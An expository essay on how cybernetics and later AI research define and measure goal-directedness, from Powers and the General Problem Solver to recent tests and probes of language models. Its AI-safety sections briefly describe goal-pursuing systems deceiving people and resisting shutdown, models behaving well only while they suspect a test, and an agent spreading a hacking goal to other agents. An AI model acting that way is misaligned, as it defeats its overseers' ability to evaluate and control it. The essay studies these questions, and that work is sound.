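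He blamed part of the trouble on a diagram in Wiener's book. It showed the reference value as an arrow labelled "input", which suits a machine whose user sets the goal. Psychologists took the arrow for a stimulus, so the goal seemed to come from the environment. Researchers who studied pilots and gunners made a similar mistake when they asked people to keep a pointer on a mark and called any gap between the two an "error". A subject can just as easily hold the pointer an inch to the left of the mark, and then the gap is an error only by the experimenter's standard. The instructions normally prevent this, so they hide the subject's ability to choose the reference value.

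Powers's most serious criticism was of experimental psychology's basic method, varying a stimulus and recording the response. Suppose that a bird with fixed eyes turns its head to follow a bug. If the bird is keeping the bug's image still on its retina, geometry alone determines how far the head must turn. The head matches the bug's movement so exactly that the relation looks like a law of the bird's nervous system, but an experimenter who measures it learns almost nothing about the bird. In Powers's own tracking experiments, the disturbance typically correlated with people's hand movements above 0.99, while the bar they were watching correlated with those movements below 0.1. A standard analysis would therefore have discarded the bar's position, even though it was the only variable guiding the hand.

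The results are impressive for simple tracking by practised volunteers, but they are much weaker evidence that people control some perception in everything they do. Powers admitted that he had not yet begun a serious study of human nature. He listed the 1943 paper among qualitative arguments that had failed to settle whether organisms have inner purposes.

### From error to symbolic difference

Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), another group of American psychologists, had taken up feedback and moved it towards computing. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, they proposed replacing the reflex with the test-operate-test-exit unit, or TOTE, as the basic unit of behaviour. Someone hammering a nail tests whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes if it is not, tests again, and stops once it is flush. The striking can itself consist of smaller TOTE units for lifting the hammer and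 bringing it down.

Miller, Galanter and Pribram openly acknowledged their debt to cybernetics, and called the idea that the nervous system consists of feedback loops "the cybernetic hypothesis". But while a continuously varying quantity passes round the loop in a heater, what passes round their TOTE (test-operate-test-exit) loop can be *control* in the programmer's sense, meaning which instruction comes next. The test gives a yes or a no, between actions rather than during them.

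Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further with the General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs intended to work on more than one subject. In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (1959), they call its main method means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the desired one, finds a difference, and looks up an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the operation does not apply yet, making it apply becomes a new goal. Their everyday example is a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces. The car needs a battery, so he needs a repair shop, and he needs a telephone to call the shop.

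In one of their short logic problems, the program has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of "and" |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | "If … then" in place of "or" | Rewrite as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" |
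| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

At the second line, the program first tried a rule that relates "or" to "and". The rule did not fit, and making it fit would have meant eliminating a difference just as hard to remove as the original one, so the program dropped it.

This is still error reduction, but the error is of a different kind. In the heater, the error is a number whose sign gives the direction of the correction and whose size gives the amount. A difference such as "in the wrong order" has no sign or size, so the program needs a table that links each kind of difference to the operations that affect it. Unlike a simple loop, the program can make one difference worse in order to remove a more important one. It can also ignore the details, plan a route through the simplified problem, and then try to carry it out.

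There is little evidence that cybernetics directly influenced the program. Simon knew the field, having applied the theory of servomechanisms to factory production in 1952, but none of the 1959 paper's nine references is to a cybernetic work. Newell, Shaw and Simon trace the program to their earlier theorem-prover and to recordings of students thinking aloud as they solved logic problems. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, proposes another line of descent, through the Homeostat that Ross Ashby built in 1947. The Homeostat was a set of four connected electrical units that resisted disturbances. When a current left its permitted range, the machine changed its own connections at random until it became stable again. Asaro considers this model of goal-directed search central to later AI. The program does resemble the Homeostat, though Newell, Shaw and Simon do not mention it.

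### Nilsson brings back continuous feedback

While a program is working on a logic problem, the expressions change only when the program changes them, and each operation has exactly the effect that the rules give it. But when a robot moves down a corridor, people walk in front of it, its wheels slip and its sensors give false readings, so a plan that was correct when the robot made it can be wrong a few seconds later.

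Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought ordinary programming made this worse. When one program calls another, the first normally waits until the second has finished. If something unexpected happens before then, the first can take over again only if the programmer foresaw the need to interrupt. In *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), Nilsson aimed to add continuous feedback from control theory while keeping the programmer's hierarchies and variables.

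A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of conditions, each with an action. The goal comes first and has no action attached. To drive to a given place, a robot needs only three rules:

1. If it is at the place, do nothing.
2. If it is facing the place, move forward.
3. Otherwise, turn.

The robot continually checks all the conditions and always carries out the action for the first true one. It moves forward for as long as the second condition is the first true one, not for a fixed distance. If someone knocks the robot off its heading, that condition becomes false and the robot turns until it faces its destination again. If someone carries it to its destination, it stops. Each action should normally bring about a condition higher in the list, so a setback delays the robot but does not require a new plan.

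Nilsson tested such programs on simulated robots that built structures out of bars, and on a real robot with 16 infrared and 16 sonar sensors. The real robot followed walls and corridors despite large sensor errors and people who tried to confuse it. Overshoot was again a problem, and Nilsson had to assume some slack in the conditions so that a robot close to a boundary would not switch back and forth between two actions. The programs also spend much of their computing time on conditions that turn out to be irrelevant.

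Nilsson credits control theory and its goal-seeking servomechanisms in general terms, without naming Rosenblueth or Wiener. He also traces his interest to his earlier work on Shakey, a robot of the planning era. Shakey's controller already chose actions by checking which conditions held, so planning had not entirely displaced feedback. Nilsson later made this checking continuous.

### Who assigns the goal?

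A person sets the thermostat, types in the target expression and writes the first line of Nilsson's list. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask called a goal supplied in this way a purpose *for* the system, and held that any system with a purpose for it also has a purpose *in* it. Von Glasersfeld illustrates the point with a cigarette lighter. Its inventor was tired of buying matches, so the purpose existed before the lighter did. An archaeologist who dug one up centuries later and got a flame from it would also say it was for lighting things, but that purpose would be part of the archaeologist's description.

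Second-order cybernetics took such descriptions as its subject. Its basic idea, according to Ryan's *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), is that the observer is also a system. The name goes back to a talk the anthropologist Margaret Mead gave in the late 1960s. The Austrian-born physicist Heinz von Foerster published her talk as "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" and reused the title for his own lecture in 1979. According to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*, Mead called the 1943 article "the first great paper on cybernetics".

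In that lecture, von Foerster distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems, in which the observer stipulates the system's purpose, from the cybernetics of observing systems, in which observers stipulate their own. His reasons were largely ethical. People who study a society belong to it, and if they do not state their own purposes, somebody else will do it for them. He thought failing to state their purposes also gives people an excuse to say they were only following orders.

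The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela drew a more radical conclusion in the early 1970s. They defined a living thing as an autopoietic, or self-producing, system: a network of processes that makes the components that keep the network going. A cell's metabolism builds its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. This definition does not refer to a purpose. Maturana and Varela argued that a purpose relates a system to something wider, such as its use or its surroundings, and that only an observer who sees both can make the connection. They concluded that purpose plays no part in how the system works, and they called living systems "purposeless". They were explicitly arguing against teleonomy, a term that biologists had introduced in the 1950s for goal-directedness without final causes, rather than against the 1943 paper.

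Maturana described two teams of builders. One team has a leader with the plans of a house. In the other, nobody has seen a plan, and each worker follows instructions that mention only what his neighbours are doing. Both teams produce a house, but only an onlooker could say that the second team was building one.

The example is persuasive for the second team, and Maturana thought organisms develop in that way. It is less persuasive as a claim about all purposes, because the first team's plan determines what the team builds. If someone swaps the plan for that of a barn, the team will build a barn. Similarly, changing a reference value changes what the system defends against disturbance. Maturana and Varela could answer that the reference value is one more physical state, and that calling it a goal is still the observer's choice. That is true, but calling something a sensor or a membrane is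 also the observer's choice.

The 1943 paper gives some support to both sides. Its phrase "may be interpreted" seems to let the observer decide what the goal is, much as von Foerster did. But on the next page Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow write that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". Powers's test suggests a way to reconcile the two views. The observer has to propose a goal, as researchers who measure goal-directedness in AI systems also do, but the system's response to disturbances shows whether the proposal was right.

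In the 1970s, Varela had argued that self-production made purpose dispensable, but he later came to see it as the source of purpose. In *Life after Kant* (2002), he and the German biologist and philosopher Andreas Weber drew on Immanuel Kant and Hans Jonas to argue that organisms have purposes that nobody assigns to them. In their view, because a bacterium constantly produces itself, some things are good or bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching. Sugar, for example, is only a molecule until there is a bacterium that needs it to go on existing.

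The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected in 2005 that self-production alone cannot explain how a living bacterium could be doing better or worse, since a system either produces itself or does not. He also required that the organism detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. This comes close to negative feedback, except that the limits follow from what the organism is, so nobody has to set them.

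## Tests for goal-directedness in AI systems

An AI system has no goals by the standard that Di Paolo applied to bacteria, because it does not have to keep itself alive. Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, still need to know whether a system pursues goals, because many of their arguments about risk assume that it does. Unlike a system that only reacts to its inputs, a system that strongly pursues almost any long-term goal has reason to gather resources, deceive people who might interfere, and stop them from switching it off.

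Calling an AI system an "agent" does not establish whether it is goal-directed. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that the term still has no standard definition. OpenAI uses it for systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic uses it for language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. We could know that a system fits either description and still not know what it would do if circumstances changed.

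### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. They write that their definition can be read as either an alternative to or an elaboration of two older ideas. The first is the cybernetic idea that an agent's behaviour adapts to achieve an objective, for which they cite Ashby and Wiener. The second is the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

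In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Ice on the floor sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese should start trying to go left. The mouse counts as an agent if it makes this switch after enough trials to learn about the change.

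A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat fails too. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then turns on more cooling whenever the room gets colder, so negative feedback becomes positive feedback. An ordinary thermostat is teleological by the 1943 definition, and it also passes Powers's test, which disturbs the temperature but does not change the heater's effect.

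Kenton and colleagues add that if the designers had known about the change, they would have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat and its design process therefore adapt as a combined system, which counts as an agent. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a policy to earn more reward. After training, the policy no longer changes, so in general it is not an agent by itself. The policy and its training process together are an agent, because retraining would produce a different policy. Jonas also placed much of a simple machine's goal-directedness in its maker, but here the maker can be an algorithm.

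In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) cite the 1943 and 1950 papers and consider the feedback definition consistent with reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose because a reward scores an attempt but, unlike an error signal, does not show which way to correct it.

The conclusion about trained policies may not apply to language models. Their internal settings also stay fixed after training, but a model given a note that the controls are now reversed can adjust its actions without retraining.

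### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They start from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict what it does. They express a hypothesized goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

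A goal alone does not predict behaviour, because a system can pursue it well or badly. For each level of success, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it, to add as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal. It then finds the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour and compares its predictions with guesswork.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The possible predictions are that it goes towards the cheese with probability *q*, for any *q* from 0 to 1. Each prediction scores the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The best choice is *q* = 0.8, which scores

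0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A prediction of 0.9 would score −0.54, and guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the improvement over guessing:

−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

An optimal mouse always goes to the cheese, so the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1. The mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

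| Probability of going towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese as high a score as one that always finds it. They accept this because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They note that the score for avoidance could be made negative.

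The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a simulated 4-by-10 grid, the score of an optimal policy fell when the researchers enlarged the target area from one square to several. If many policies would reach the target, reaching it is weak evidence that a system was aiming for it.

The triviality objection also has a mathematical form. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of actions the system performed and 0 to every other sequence. If maximising a utility function were enough to make a system goal-directed, a robot that only twitches would be perfectly pursuing the goal of making those twitches.

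MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the candidate goal. An investigator can measure how goal-directed the mouse is towards its final position, but not towards the moves themselves. This works best where actions and outcomes are easy to separate. A language model acts by producing text, and the researchers think measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would not be very informative. An investigator would have to choose an effect of the text, such as a reader's change of mind. If the system is pursuing an outcome that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

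Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese. Searching for cheese and wandering then look the same, which is the problem of failure again. They think this makes the definition too permissive, since all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. But they acknowledge that the score is 0 in every case. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and behaviour in a maze without cheese gives no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

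### Effort and ability

A system can also score badly because it is bad at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two in eight language models. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

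Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model's skill at measuring blocks would allow 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its score is 2/3. A better measurer might have reached 19 cm, but that does not lower the model's score.

The models worked with three to five simulated blocks and could measure each one any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. To test how well each model could measure, the researchers also had it estimate the height of a single block as a separate task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and continued without taking more. In a test on another model, an instruction to "really go for it" improved the result, but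 it still fell far short of what the model's abilities allowed.

Most of the models, which are now well out of date, fell short of full goal-directedness. Their ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, so the score seems to reflect something about the models themselves. It is less clear that they lacked motivation. Developers may also train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those goals instead. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only for the goal in the prompt. Powers had made a similar complaint about tracking experiments.

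### What past behaviour leaves open

Rosenblueth and Wiener held in 1950 that purpose must be recognisable from the act. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can predict what a system will do in a new setting from its behaviour in a familiar one. Their basic assumptions favour the observer, who knows the system's goal and has unlimited records of its choices and their results. They also assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its choices in the familiar setting and always does what it expects to work best.

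One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at an improved level. The system could have either of two internal models of the disease that both fit all the records but imply different success rates for the new patients.

| | Usual patients, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
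|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

For the new patients, a system with the first model would choose B, and one with the second would choose A. Nobody can tell from the records which model the system has, so nobody can predict its choice, even though its goal is not in doubt.

Bellot and colleagues prove more generally that if the system learns that part of its environment has changed, but not how, an observer cannot rule out any of its possible choices. The observer can sometimes predict more after learning the exact change or watching the system in several environments. Levine describes a related theorem by Richens and Everitt. If an agent responds nearly optimally to a wide enough range of changes, observers who know its goal can use its choices to infer its model of the causes that matter to that goal. Without further assumptions, however,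 observers cannot infer both the goal and the model from behaviour, because many combinations of the two would produce the same choices.

Investigators can put a system in a new setting and watch what it does, but this only helps if it behaves there as it would outside a test. Unlike a thermostat, a language model can suspect that it is being tested, and some have said so during tests. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently. But a system with goals that its developers would reject could behave well for as long as it thought they might be watching, so good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

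### Looking inside the model

This is one reason to abandon the 1943 paper's restriction to inputs and outputs. Another is that a system pursuing a goal may fail because it represents its surroundings inaccurately. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both the behaviour and the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model received a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floors to dense mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

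The AI system's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which is modest evidence of plasticity.

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games.

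In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with making purposiveness something that engineers could mechanise. But Ferreira objects that feedback explains how a system pursues a target once that target is active, not which of several targets becomes active. For example, feedback could explain why a system in a maze steadily approaches a key or the exit, but not why the key attracts it when the maze has no door.

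Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict what was in each square of the grid. Probes are small classifiers that take as input a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. On 11 by 11 grids, the better type of probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly. The maps built from these predictions were blurry, but even on the largest grids they placed the goal less than two steps from its true position on average.

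These maps are relevant to the problem of failure. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. In those cases the model may have been pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map. Some of the agreement could be due to chance, because on an open grid two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal. Across all moves, the model's choices fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map.

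The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations just before the model began its written reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations just after, compared with 25% for guessing. For five moves in a row, the decoder did better with the earlier activations than the later ones, getting 7.3% right compared with about 0.1% for guessing. One interpretation is that the model starts with a rough plan and narrows its focus to the next step as it reasons.

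None of this shows that the model uses the map to make its choices. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains, which is good evidence that the dial sets its target. Arghal and colleagues ran a comparable test, replacing the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The prompt also named the goal, so the study does not show that probes could find a goal that nobody knew about.

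Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a network's goal can be identified from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks that involved sorting points into two groups, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because networks can realise the same goal in many different ways, so no single internal pattern marks it. However, sorting points is hardly a goal in the sense that worries alignment researchers, and parameters are harder to interpret than activations recorded during a task.

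### Whose goals are they?

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or simply food. It might even find the cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, in which case the goal is not entirely inside the mouse. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's strategy, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a measurement describes the fit between a system and the framework someone uses to study it. This gives the observer much the same role as in von Foerster's account.

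The competing mice make goal-directedness hard to calculate, but this doesn't show that there is no fact about it. An experimenter can also learn something about which cheese the mouse wants by offering it a different one. Every score depends on a choice of outcomes and possible actions, but once someone has made that choice, everyone who calculates the score for the mouse above will get 0.19.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not entirely reject such measures, but they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. Those simulations could also give misleading results if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

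A more basic objection is that software cannot have goals, and that the goal belongs only to the human operator. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers, but thinks the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, an AI agent supplied hundreds of others with the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and they adopted it.

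Someone who holds the objection could reply that a description can be useful without being true. A ship's crew might find it useful to think that a torpedo wants to hit them, and Jonas would still have said that the purpose was the navy's. A goal that one program passes to another also need not become the second program's own. Everitt and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models are not best understood as agents, citing a *Science* article by Henry Farrell and others that treats large AI models as cultural and social technologies.

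The objection is harder to apply to goals that nobody supplied. Levine cites experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues on agents that learn a different goal from the one their designers rewarded. In one, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran to the end without it. The designers had rewarded it for getting the coin, so if reaching the end was a goal, it was not one they had supplied. The experiment does not show that reaching the end mattered to the agent in the way that loyalty or fear mattered to the pilot in Jonas's example, because a test that only compares actions with outcomes could not detect that.
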